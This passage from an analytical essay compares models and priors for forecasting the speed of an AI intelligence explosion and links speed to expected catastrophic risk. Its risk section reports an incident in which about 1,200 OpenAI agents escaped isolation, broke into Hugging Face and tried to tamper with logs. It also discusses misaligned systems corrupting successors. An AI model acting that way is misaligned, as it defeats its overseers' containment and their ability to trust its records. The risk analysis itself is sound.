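which leaves a 12% chance of an explosion within ten years. Starting the count in 2012, when deep learning began its rapid rise, leaves only 14 years without an explosion. The same rule then gives 6% for the next year and 40% for the next ten.

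The rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is implausibly high for an ambitious technology. In his report on semi-informative priors, which concerns the arrival of AGI, Tom Davidson avoids this by choosing the first-year chance separately, based on the record of other ambitious research goals. If the first-year chance is 1/f, the chance after n failures is 1/(f + n). With f = 300 and a start in 1956, the chance of an explosion within ten years falls from 12% under the original rule to 2.6%. The method is "semi-informative" because it uses only the history of attempts and a few broad comparisons, and leaves out how close current systems appear to be. It also doesn't estimate how fast an explosion would be once it began.

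Freitas-Groff uses a related prior for inventions, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which puts more probability near 0 and 1 than in the middle. After n threatening inventions without human extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(n + 1). With seven such inventions, the risk is 6.3%, compared with 11% under Laplace's rule. The record rules out very little, since even with a 48% risk per invention, humanity would have a 1% chance of surviving all seven. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the extinction estimates depend heavily on the prior, because nobody has observed human extinction.

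### Asking experts

A survey can collect opinions about an explosion directly, without a model of how it would happen. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts received answers from 738 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked them about the argument that, once AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was "about an even chance" that the argument was broadly correct.

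That answer is hard to turn into a distribution for r. The question concerned all technology, whereas r describes AI software. A respondent who expected the feedback loop to work but take ten years would also have to reject the argument as stated. The survey used five probability bands, and "even chance" covered roughly 41% to 60%. Even a precise answer would give only the chance of a tenfold acceleration within the stated time, not the chances of much larger accelerations.

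The survey also predates ChatGPT, and only about one in six of the researchers invited took part. Researchers can publish machine learning papers without knowing how research effort turns into progress across a whole field. Forethought's best guess of 1 to 4 for r is also expert judgement, from people who have studied that relationship closely. It estimates the right quantity, but it reflects the views of two authors.

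A question to experts is useful in an expected-value calculation only if it names the quantity, the starting conditions and several probability levels. For example, an expert could assume that AI does all the research on fixed hardware and give the values that r has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. Turning those three values into a full distribution would still require choosing a curve to join them.

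### Priors meant to express ignorance

An analyst who distrusts all these sources might try to assume nothing. The oldest rule for doing so is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one. For a quantity with a known range, it gives a uniform distribution, in which intervals of equal length have equal probability.

Whether a distribution is uniform depends on how the quantity is written. If we treat the ends of Forethought's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, as firm limits, then 1/r ranges from 0.28 to 2.5. This reciprocal is the number of times cumulative research effort must double to double software efficiency, and it is as natural a quantity as r. Somebody who knows only the range of r knows only the range of 1/r, so both should be uniform, but a uniform distribution for r makes the distribution for 1/r non-uniform.

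| What the analyst treats as uniform | Probability that r is above 1 |
|---|---|
| r | 81% |
| the logarithm of r | 58% |
| 1/r | 33% |

Uniform distributions over r and over 1/r give different probabilities because taking the reciprocal stretches some parts of the range and compresses others. If r is uniform between 0.4 and 3.6, the probability that it exceeds 1 is 2.6/3.2, or about 81%. If 1/r is uniform over the corresponding range, that probability falls to 0.72/2.22, or about 32.5%. In general, if u = 1/r is uniform, the density of r is proportional to |du/dr| = 1/r², so low values of r are much more probable than high ones.

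The middle row is the log-uniform distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/r. It treats r and 1/r alike, because log(1/r) = −log(r). It also stays the same when the units change, which makes it attractive for positive quantities that might vary by orders of magnitude. But this symmetry only removes the need to choose between r and 1/r. An analyst could just as well claim ignorance about λ and β, from which r is calculated.

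Suppose the exponents λ and β are independent and each is log-uniform between 0.5 and 2. Their ratio, r = λ/β, can then lie anywhere from 0.25 to 4, but it has a 75% chance of lying between 0.5 and 2. A log-uniform distribution for r over the full range would give that interval only a 50% chance. Someone who is uncertain about both exponents can therefore still be somewhat confident that their ratio is near 1, because many combinations of λ and β produce such ratios, whereas a ratio of 4 requires the highest λ and the lowest β.

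The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior that gives consistent answers when a quantity is rewritten. His prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected data distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown. The rule gives a uniform prior for r if measurements of r have an error of fixed absolute size, and a log-uniform prior if the error is a fixed percentage. Rewriting r as 1/r no longer causes a contradiction, because the Fisher information changes too, so that the rule assigns the same probabilities either way.

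A drawback of Jeffreys's rule is that the prior depends on the design of the experiment. For an unknown chance of success in a fixed number of trials, the rule gives the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution that Freitas-Groff uses. For an experiment that continues until the first success, it gives a different prior, with more weight near zero. But what someone knows about an intelligence explosion shouldn't depend on how they plan to observe it. The rule is also hard to apply to r, because analysts disagree about what the measurements are and how large their errors might be.

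Maximum entropy is another rule, which chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that agree with what the analyst knows. Entropy is −Σ p × log(p), and for a finite list of outcomes it is greatest when all are equally likely. The result depends on which facts the analyst supplies:

| What the analyst knows about r | Maximum-entropy distribution |
|---|---|
| lower and upper limits | uniform |
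| r is positive, and its mean | exponential |
| mean and variance of log r | log-normal |

If an analyst knows only that r is positive with a mean of 1.3, the rule gives an exponential distribution. Its density is highest at zero, and the probability that r exceeds 1 is 46%, although the mean is above 1. Few people who had looked at the data would accept that shape for r. For continuous quantities, the analyst also still has to decide which scale counts as neutral before applying the rule, because entropy calculated for r differs from entropy calculated for 1/r.

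### Turning an interval into a distribution

An interval gives only two points of a distribution. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for r in computer vision, 0.727 to 2.094, is usually read to mean that r has a 5% chance of being below 0.727 and a 5% chance of being above 2.094. This assumes equal tails, which a 90% interval need not have. The analyst must then choose a shape for the distribution.

For the log-normal shape that Li and colleagues assume, the centre of the bell curve for ln r is halfway between the logarithms of the two ends:

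(ln 0.727 + ln 2.094)/2 = 0.21

That gives their median of e^0.21, or 1.23. In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation of ln r is

(ln 2.094 − ln 0.727)/(2 × 1.645) = 0.32

For a 95% interval, the value is 1.96 instead of 1.645. Mistaking one interval for the other makes the curve too wide or too narrow by almost a fifth.

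Other shapes fit the same two points. The table compares three, each with a 5% chance on either side of the interval.

| Shape | Median of r | Chance that r is above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 1.23 | 1 in 350 |
| Normal | 1.41 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Log-uniform | 1.23 | none |

The published medians are a partial check on the shape of the distribution. Ho and Whitfill's median for computer vision is 1.26, close to the medians of the log-normal and log-uniform curves and well below that of the normal curve. Their median for language models is 1.89, compared with 1.85 for a log-normal curve and 2.14 for a normal curve. These results support measuring r in ratios, but they don't distinguish a log-normal curve from a log-uniform one, because the two differ mainly in the tails. Maximum entropy doesn't determine the tails either. Given only the two points, it spreads the middle 90% of the probability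 evenly across the interval, but spreading the remaining 10% requires outer limits.

Many published ranges are not probability intervals. One input to Tadepalli's model describes how quickly research tasks become rarer as they get longer. The lower end of its range comes from the same data with a different cut-off, and the upper end comes from a study of other software developers. He uses a log-uniform distribution over this range and treats its ends as hard limits. For another input, which measures how easily one kind of research task can substitute for another, he uses a uniform distribution over a range assembled from several models and studies.

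These choices can move the central estimate as well as the spread. Tadepalli calculates a counterpart to r for AI's ability to take over more research tasks, also with a threshold of 1. His best guesses for the inputs give a value of 3.45, but drawing the inputs from their distributions gives a median of only 2.01. The median is lower largely because his best guesses for these two inputs lie towards the upper ends of their ranges, while the distributions give lower values just as much weight.

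## Simulated forecasts of how fast and how far

Once an analyst has a probability distribution for each input, a Monte Carlo simulation can show what the inputs imply together. A computer picks a random value from each input's distribution, runs the growth equation with those values, records how fast and how far software improved, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that end in a given outcome estimates its probability, if the equation and the input distributions are right.

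More draws reduce only the sampling error, not errors caused by a wrong range for an input. With 200,000 draws, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

### After full automation, on fixed hardware

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's simulation, which Forethought published in August 2025, begins on the day AI can do all AI research. They assume that the developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They also assume that the hardware stays the same from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

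| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first three inputs have the most influence on the results. The fourth, p, is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the amount of labour suddenly doubles. It affects how strongly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

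The ceiling has a uniform distribution and the other inputs have log-uniform ones. For example, the initial speed-up is 2 × 16^u, where u is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The speed-up is therefore as likely to be between 2 and 8 as between 8 and 32.

Each draw then goes through the following steps:

1. Divide three months, the recent doubling time of software, by the initial speed-up. This gives the first doubling time.
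2. Double the software and add the doubling time to the clock.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which shortens it if r is above 1 and lengthens it if r is below 1.
4. Lower r by a fixed step, which is just large enough to bring r to zero at the ceiling.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the software reaches the ceiling, and note the most progress that fell within any twelve months.

Step 3 is the basic model's rule that each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, with λ replaced by p and β by p/r.

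Forethought reports the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and attributes half of that progress to software and half to hardware. A year of AI progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. Forethought also treats each order of magnitude below the ceiling as one year of AI progress, so a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away takes 88 doublings to reach.

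With all four inputs at their medians, the first doubling takes 11 days and the next is 3% shorter. Progress is fastest after nearly five months, when software doubles in less than nine days, and then slows as r falls below 1. The first year contains about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of AI progress. It would have contained 32 if the pace had stayed at eight times the recent pace, so acceleration adds little in this case.

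The distance to the ceiling matters much more when r starts higher. Because r falls in equal steps, progress accelerates for a fraction 1 − 1/r of that distance, where r is the starting value. This fraction is about 17% if r starts at 1.2 and 72% if it starts at 3.6. Forethought warns that this rule could be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall early because further gains require enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

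### Where the speed-up and the ceiling come from

The range for r is an estimate from computer vision with several adjustments, but the other two main inputs are based on less data. For the initial speed-up, Forethought compares several rough methods. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated how much the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5, which corresponds to about 10 for software alone. When they estimated each source of gain separately, the figure for software was 28.

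The research equation gives a speedup of about 15, the product of two gains. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and researchers who think 30 times as fast multiply it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The second gain is larger because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anybody else's work. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would have found many of the easier improvements before full automation.

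To estimate the ceiling on efficiency gains, Forethought compares AI training with human learning. It assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, and that the human brain performs about 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would then be a gain of four orders of magnitude, which Forethought widens to a range of two to six.

Human learning also leaves room for improvement. Forethought lists seven possible gains, including more data than a person can take in during a lifetime (a factor of 10 to 100,000), better data (3 to 300) and learning methods that the brain's physical structure doesn't allow (3 to 100). Multiplied together, the low estimates give about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones about 14. Forethought cuts the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because it may have counted some gains twice.

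Multiplying all the high estimates together also exaggerates the uncertainty, unless the seven gains tend to be large or small together. If they were independent, a range about half as wide would give the same confidence. But Forethought acknowledges that most of the individual ranges are guesses, and it considers the ceiling the most uncertain part of the model.

### Three years or ten years of progress in one

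Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years do. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. These figures are rounded because Forethought asks readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

The initial speed-up alone would give close to the unrounded result in one case, but a very different result in the other. Making three years of AI progress within a year requires software to improve at an average of six times its recent pace. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up and there were no ceiling, this would happen whenever the speed-up was at least 6. The probability of that is ln(32/6)/ln(16), or 60%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each outcome.

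| Outcome | Full simulation | Constant pace, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more within one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, draws in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows or reaches the ceiling. The 60% therefore depends more on the initial speed-up than on r, even though most of the debate concerns r. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results, because even the largest initial speed-up, 32, would bring only about five years of AI progress in four months at a constant pace.

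The ceiling matters most for the extreme outcomes. In 40% of the draws, it is less than ten years of progress away, so ten years of progress cannot happen at any speed. No draw can contain 30 years of progress, because the highest ceiling is 16 years. Forethought's statement that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a major change of paradigm follows from the range chosen for the ceiling.

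Forethought also ran two variants of the model. In the first, developers have to keep retraining their AI systems, and each time the pace of software progress doubles, they use one extra doubling of software to halve the length of training. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For ten years of progress in one year, the chance is 19% with retraining and 17% without it. The effect is small partly because retraining also softens slowdowns, since developers can let training take longer when progress slows.

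In the second variant, the speed-up builds over five years instead of arriving all at once. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changes, but the chance of ten rises from 17% to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to two other changes in this variant. The simulation starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, so the median of r rises from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median ceiling from 11 to 14. Forethought says its main conclusion holds in both variants, but the near-doubling in the chance of ten matters if most of the expected harm comes from the fastest outcomes.

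All of these probabilities are conditional on full automation. If full automation had a 50% chance of happening by some date, the chance that it happened by then and led to three years of progress within one year would be about 29%. Holding hardware fixed lowers the forecast, because growth in computing power would add to the progress, while assuming that nobody ever pauses raises it.

### While people still do part of the research

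Tadepalli models an earlier period, in which AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. The share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stay fixed.

An explosion in this model has to meet two conditions. The first concerns capability, the share of tasks that AI can do. Research needs all of its tasks, so the ones left to people limit its output. If people still have to do 10% of the tasks, and tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output only tenfold. At Tadepalli's best guess for how well they substitute, the limit is about 370-fold. To keep progress accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep raising this limit.

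The second condition concerns efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of given hardware on tasks it can already do. In the model, efficiency gains increase the supply of AI labour, as population growth increases the supply of human labour. Without these gains, fixed hardware supplies a fixed amount of AI labour, and automating more tasks spreads that labour more thinly.

Tadepalli writes each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1:

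efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

| Input | Best guess | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth of efficiency per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
| g_R, growth of research labour per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
| g_h, growth of the time horizon per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
| s, share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
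| k, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
| σ, how well tasks substitute for one another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the system completes half of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. If people do 40% of the work now, they do 16% after one doubling and 6.4% after two. The evidence for k is thin, since the best guess comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

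In 200,000 draws, both ratios exceed 1 in 49%, only the capability ratio does in 37%, only the efficiency ratio does in 7%, and neither does in 7%. The efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so when an explosion fails in this model, it is usually because AI doesn't become efficient to run quickly enough. The result that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is more robust than the 49% figure because it depends only on which ratio is lower, not on whether either exceeds 1.

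Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the input distributions to span the published evidence, so they do not necessarily reflect how likely anyone thinks each value is. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development. The model leaves out the need for computation to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion. It also counts AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency on that task, which leaves out one way an explosion might happen. An analyst who uses 49% as a probability is treating Tadepalli's distributions as personal beliefs and assuming that the omissions cancel out.

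### Which input matters most

Tadepalli also calculates how much of the uncertainty about an explosion comes from each input. He scores a draw as 1 if it explodes and 0 if it does not. The variance of this score is 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.25. The Sobol index of an input is the share of that variance which would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the input's exact value and nothing else:

Sobol index = 1 − (average variance left after learning the input) / (total variance)

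The index is 0.45 for efficiency growth, 0.11 for the growth of research labour and 0.02 or less for each of the others. Learning the exact rate of efficiency growth would reduce the variance from 0.25 to about 0.14 on average, which is the variance of an event with an 84% chance. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

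Learning all five other inputs would remove only 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% comes from the interaction between efficiency growth and those inputs, so learning just one side would not remove it. For example, efficiency growth of 1.0 a year is enough if research labour grows at 0.8 but too little if it grows at 1.1.

Growth in the time horizon has a Sobol index of 0.00, although an explosion would be impossible in the model if horizons stopped growing. The index is low because the range for horizon growth is narrow and the capability condition usually holds comfortably throughout it. A Sobol index measures how much an input contributes to the uncertainty the analyst has assumed, so a different range would give a different index.

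Tadepalli draws a policy conclusion from the same ratios. In the model, a cap that held efficiency returns at 1 or below would prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved. At the best guess of 1.07, this means lowering returns by about 6%. If returns are 2.52, the top of the 95% interval, the cut would have to be 60%. A 6% cut would lower the median to about 1, so efficiency returns would still be above 1 in roughly half of the draws.

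### From today's systems to superintelligence

Some simulations start before full automation and also let hardware grow. Davidson built an early one in 2023. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it, the model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. It estimates how much AI must improve to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Automation speeds up research, which brings further automation closer.

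With Davidson's own input distributions, going from 20% to full automation of the economy took a median of 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of simulation runs ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the model gives medians for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

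The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the other large model of this kind in December 2025. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. Forethought's simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the one in that scenario. The group's newer model has three stages:

- AI progresses from today's systems to an automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff.
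- It then becomes a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete.
- It finally becomes a superintelligence, which surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Once coding is automated, most of the acceleration comes from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Faster coding helps less and less because computation for experiments is limited. Better taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, a condition much like r being above 1. In some draws, superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months, while in others progress slows until the developer gets more computing power.

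The forecasters choose their own distributions for inputs such as how quickly AI's research taste improves and how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. They then adjust the results by judgement. With Eli Lifland's inputs in December 2025, the simulated chance of superintelligence within one year of the automated coder was 26%, and within three years 43%. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less for the speed of an explosion than for its date.

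The forecast dates have moved a great deal. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, and the group attributed more of that shift to better modelling than to new evidence. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's time horizons had grown faster than expected. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

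By August, the group preferred a different measure, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. In a simplified version of the model, the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the speed-up of an automated coder at 20. The excess over 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is for an automated coder in May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

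Forecasts of the explosion's speed have changed less, and in August they became somewhat slower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) began to simulate the training runs that new software needs before it can improve an AI system, which reduced the forecast chance of a very fast explosion. Retraining had hardly any effect in Forethought's variant, where developers can keep shortening their training runs by giving up some of the software gains.

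Brendan Halstead made two further adjustments to the simulated time between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for faster chip production, he capped each draw at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal chances. To allow for delays that nobody has thought to model, he gave each draw a 25% chance of a six-month minimum.

The expected start moved again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had caused perhaps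 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for that estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

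In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. His data include little from Anthropic, the company METR studied, because Anthropic has released less detail. Both sets of evidence could be accurate, since well-defined test tasks are easier to automate than ordinary research work.

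An earlier start also doesn't imply a faster explosion. The date the superhuman researcher arrives and the time from then to superintelligence are separate outputs of the model, and new evidence can change one without changing the other much.

### Why the headline numbers cannot be averaged

The main results of the four models look comparable, but they describe different events under different conditions.

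| Model | Starting point | Hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI does all AI research | fixed | 57% chance of at least 3 years of progress within one year |
| Tadepalli | AI does part of AI research | fixed | self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of draws |
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks | grows | median of 2.9 years to full automation |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland's inputs | AI does all coding | grows | 26% chance of superintelligence within one year |

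A simulation draw can count toward Forethought's 57% without being an explosion by Tadepalli's definition, because a large initial speed-up can compress years of progress into months even when r is below 1. For example, if the initial speed-up is 16, r starts at 0.9 and the other inputs are at their medians, three years of progress happen in just over eight months.

The reverse is also possible. If the lower of Tadepalli's two ratios is 1.05, progress accelerates without end and the draw counts as an explosion. In the long run, however, each 1% increase in cumulative research effort raises the growth rate by only 0.05%, so cumulative effort has to increase about a millionfold to double the growth rate. The ratio alone doesn't determine how many years that takes, so we can't tell from the 49% how many explosions would be fast.

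To combine the models, an analyst would have to estimate the probability of the same event under the same conditions in each, such as three years of progress within the year after full automation, with hardware growing as expected. Forethought's simulation would need a forecast of hardware growth. The AI Futures model would need a common unit of progress, since it reports the time between milestones. Tadepalli's model couldn't give the probability, because AI research never becomes fully automated in it.

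## From a distribution of speeds to expected harm and benefit

Calculating expected harm requires a risk curve as well as a forecast of speed, such as a forecast that AI will make ten years of progress in one year. The risk curve, H(s), gives the probability of catastrophe when s years of progress at today's pace happen in one calendar year.

### Why the curve might rise

Faster progress leaves less time to correct errors. Suppose developers need three months to find and repair a fault in an AI system. At a speed of 2, AI makes six months of progress in that time, and at a speed of 10 it makes two and a half years of progress. By then, the developers may have used the faulty system to build several successors. Chan and colleagues add that governments would have less time to agree to slow or forgo a dangerous capability. They also say that advances could arrive in a bad order, with systems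 skilled in biology appearing before safeguards against their misuse.

Oversight may also weaken. People who do less of the research lose the expertise to spot problems, and a misaligned system, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could corrupt the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Containment can therefore fail at today's pace, but we can't estimate from one incident how much more often it would fail at ten times the pace.

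The third premise concerns rivals. When progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that if progress accelerates sharply, the leader could pull many effective years ahead. At a speed of 10, a three-month lag equals two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of such a lead could tempt rivals to strike first. They also expect that a government whose key functions run on AI would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power. The lead would be smaller if rivals could copy or steal the leader's methods, and it would shrink once the leader reached the ceiling.

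### Why it might be flatter, or fall at first

If AI sped up safety research and defence as much as it sped up the threats, faster progress would not leave society further behind. Chan and colleagues think this could happen in largely digital fields such as cyber security. It is less likely where defence depends on slow steps in the physical world. Suppose three quarters of the work on a safeguard can be done ten times as fast and the rest, such as trials on people, can't speed up at all. The whole job then takes 0.25 + 0.75/10 = 0.325 of its former time, so it is done only about three times as fast, while the threats may arrive ten times as fast.

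Slow progress also has a downside, because it prolongs any period in which the world is vulnerable. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as humanity remains exposed. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could remove most state risks, so each year of delay adds a year of exposure to them.

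The two effects together can produce a curve that falls before it rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has to pass through a dangerous stage ten years of progress long. Every calendar year spent in that stage carries a 0.2% risk, and speed itself adds 0.5% for each unit of s. For small risks, the total is roughly

H(s) = 2%/s + 0.5% × s

The risk is 2.5% at a speed of 1, 2% at a speed of 2 and 5.2% at a speed of 10. On this curve, slowing a very fast explosion reduces risk, but slowing it below a speed of 2 increases risk again.

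To put numbers on the exposure argument, McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural risks add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, but human-made ones add more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) quotes Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. The other risks come to less than 0.1 points a year. On these figures, a year of alignment research lowers the risk by more than ten times as much as a year of exposure to other risks raises it. Both sides of the comparison are guesses, though, and they concern the date of superintelligence rather than the speed of an explosion.

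### Which links have numbers behind them

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| From research inputs to speed | estimates of r and simulations, with wide ranges |
| From speed to the time left for corrections | arithmetic |
| From extra time to lower risk | guesses, such as one percentage point a year |
| From automation to weaker oversight | incidents and argument, with no measured effect of speed |
| From speed to a lead over rivals | arithmetic, if rivals don't catch up |
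| From a lead to the loss of checks on power | argument |

Most of the numerical estimates cover the steps leading up to speed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why the harms are harder to quantify. A basic insurance model multiplies how often damaging events occur by how much each one costs. Drug regulators can use such a model because doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often a drug causes it. With advanced AI, nobody can list the damaging events whose frequency and cost the model requires.

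Their remedy is for one group to write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters to assign probabilities and losses. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, with scenarios as specific as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The method could help with H(s) if underwriters priced the same scenario twice, once at a speed of 2 and once at 10. Their answers would still be judgements, but others could criticise their reasons for any difference.

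### A worked example with invented risks

The probabilities below follow from Forethought's rounded forecast. The risks are invented and serve only to show how the calculation works.

| Years of progress in one year | Probability | Risk of catastrophe (invented) | Contribution to expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 40% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| 3 to 10 | 40% | 5% | 2.0 points |
| Over 10 | 20% | 30% | 6.0 points |
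| All | 100% | | 8.4 points |

The expected risk is 8.4%, and the fastest fifth of cases accounts for 6 of the 8.4 points. If a policy slowed half of those cases enough to move them into the middle group, the probabilities would become 40%, 50% and 10%, and the expected risk would fall to 0.4 + 2.5 + 3.0, or 5.9%. The reduction of 2.5 points equals the probability moved, 10%, times the difference in risk between the two groups, 25 points.

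The 2.5-point reduction is probably an overestimate, because coarse groups exaggerate the benefit of any policy that moves cases across a boundary. An explosion slowed from 12 years of progress to 9 crosses the boundary, but its risk is unlikely to drop from 30% to 5%. If the slowed cases carried a 15% risk, the policy would reduce the expected risk by 1.5 points, to 6.9%.

The calculation also assumes that speed causes the risk. Fast explosions might be dangerous partly because reckless developers start them. If so, a limit on computing power would slow those developers without making them more careful, and the risk would fall by less than the table implies.

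These figures and the forecast behind them assume full automation of AI research. If that has a 50% chance of happening by some date, the risk from it is 4.2%, and the more generous version of the policy lowers this to just under 3%. The total risk from AI also includes the risk in futures without full automation. If the risk in those futures is 0.5%, another invented figure, the total rises by a quarter of a percentage point. The forecast of speeds must also apply to automation within the same period, since an explosion that starts in 2028 may have a different distribution of speeds from one that starts in 2045.

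### Jones on growth and extinction

If the risk curve only rises, counting harm alone always favours slower progress. Deciding how much risk is worth taking requires counting the benefits too. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs both in two models where AI raises consumption but may kill everyone.

In the first model, society chooses the number of years T for which to use the AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries an extinction risk δ. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The objective is expected welfare:

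e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

The first factor is the chance of survival, N is the population, u is the utility of a person's consumption, c₀ is consumption today and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Death has a utility of zero. The best choice is to use the AI until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI brings a gain of g and a loss of δ × v, so it is worthwhile as long as v is below g/δ. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, dividing a value of $250,000 for a year of life by consumption of about $40,000 a person. As people get richer, v rises, and eventually it exceeds g/δ and further growth is not worth the danger.

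How quickly v rises depends on risk aversion, γ (gamma), in a standard utility function:

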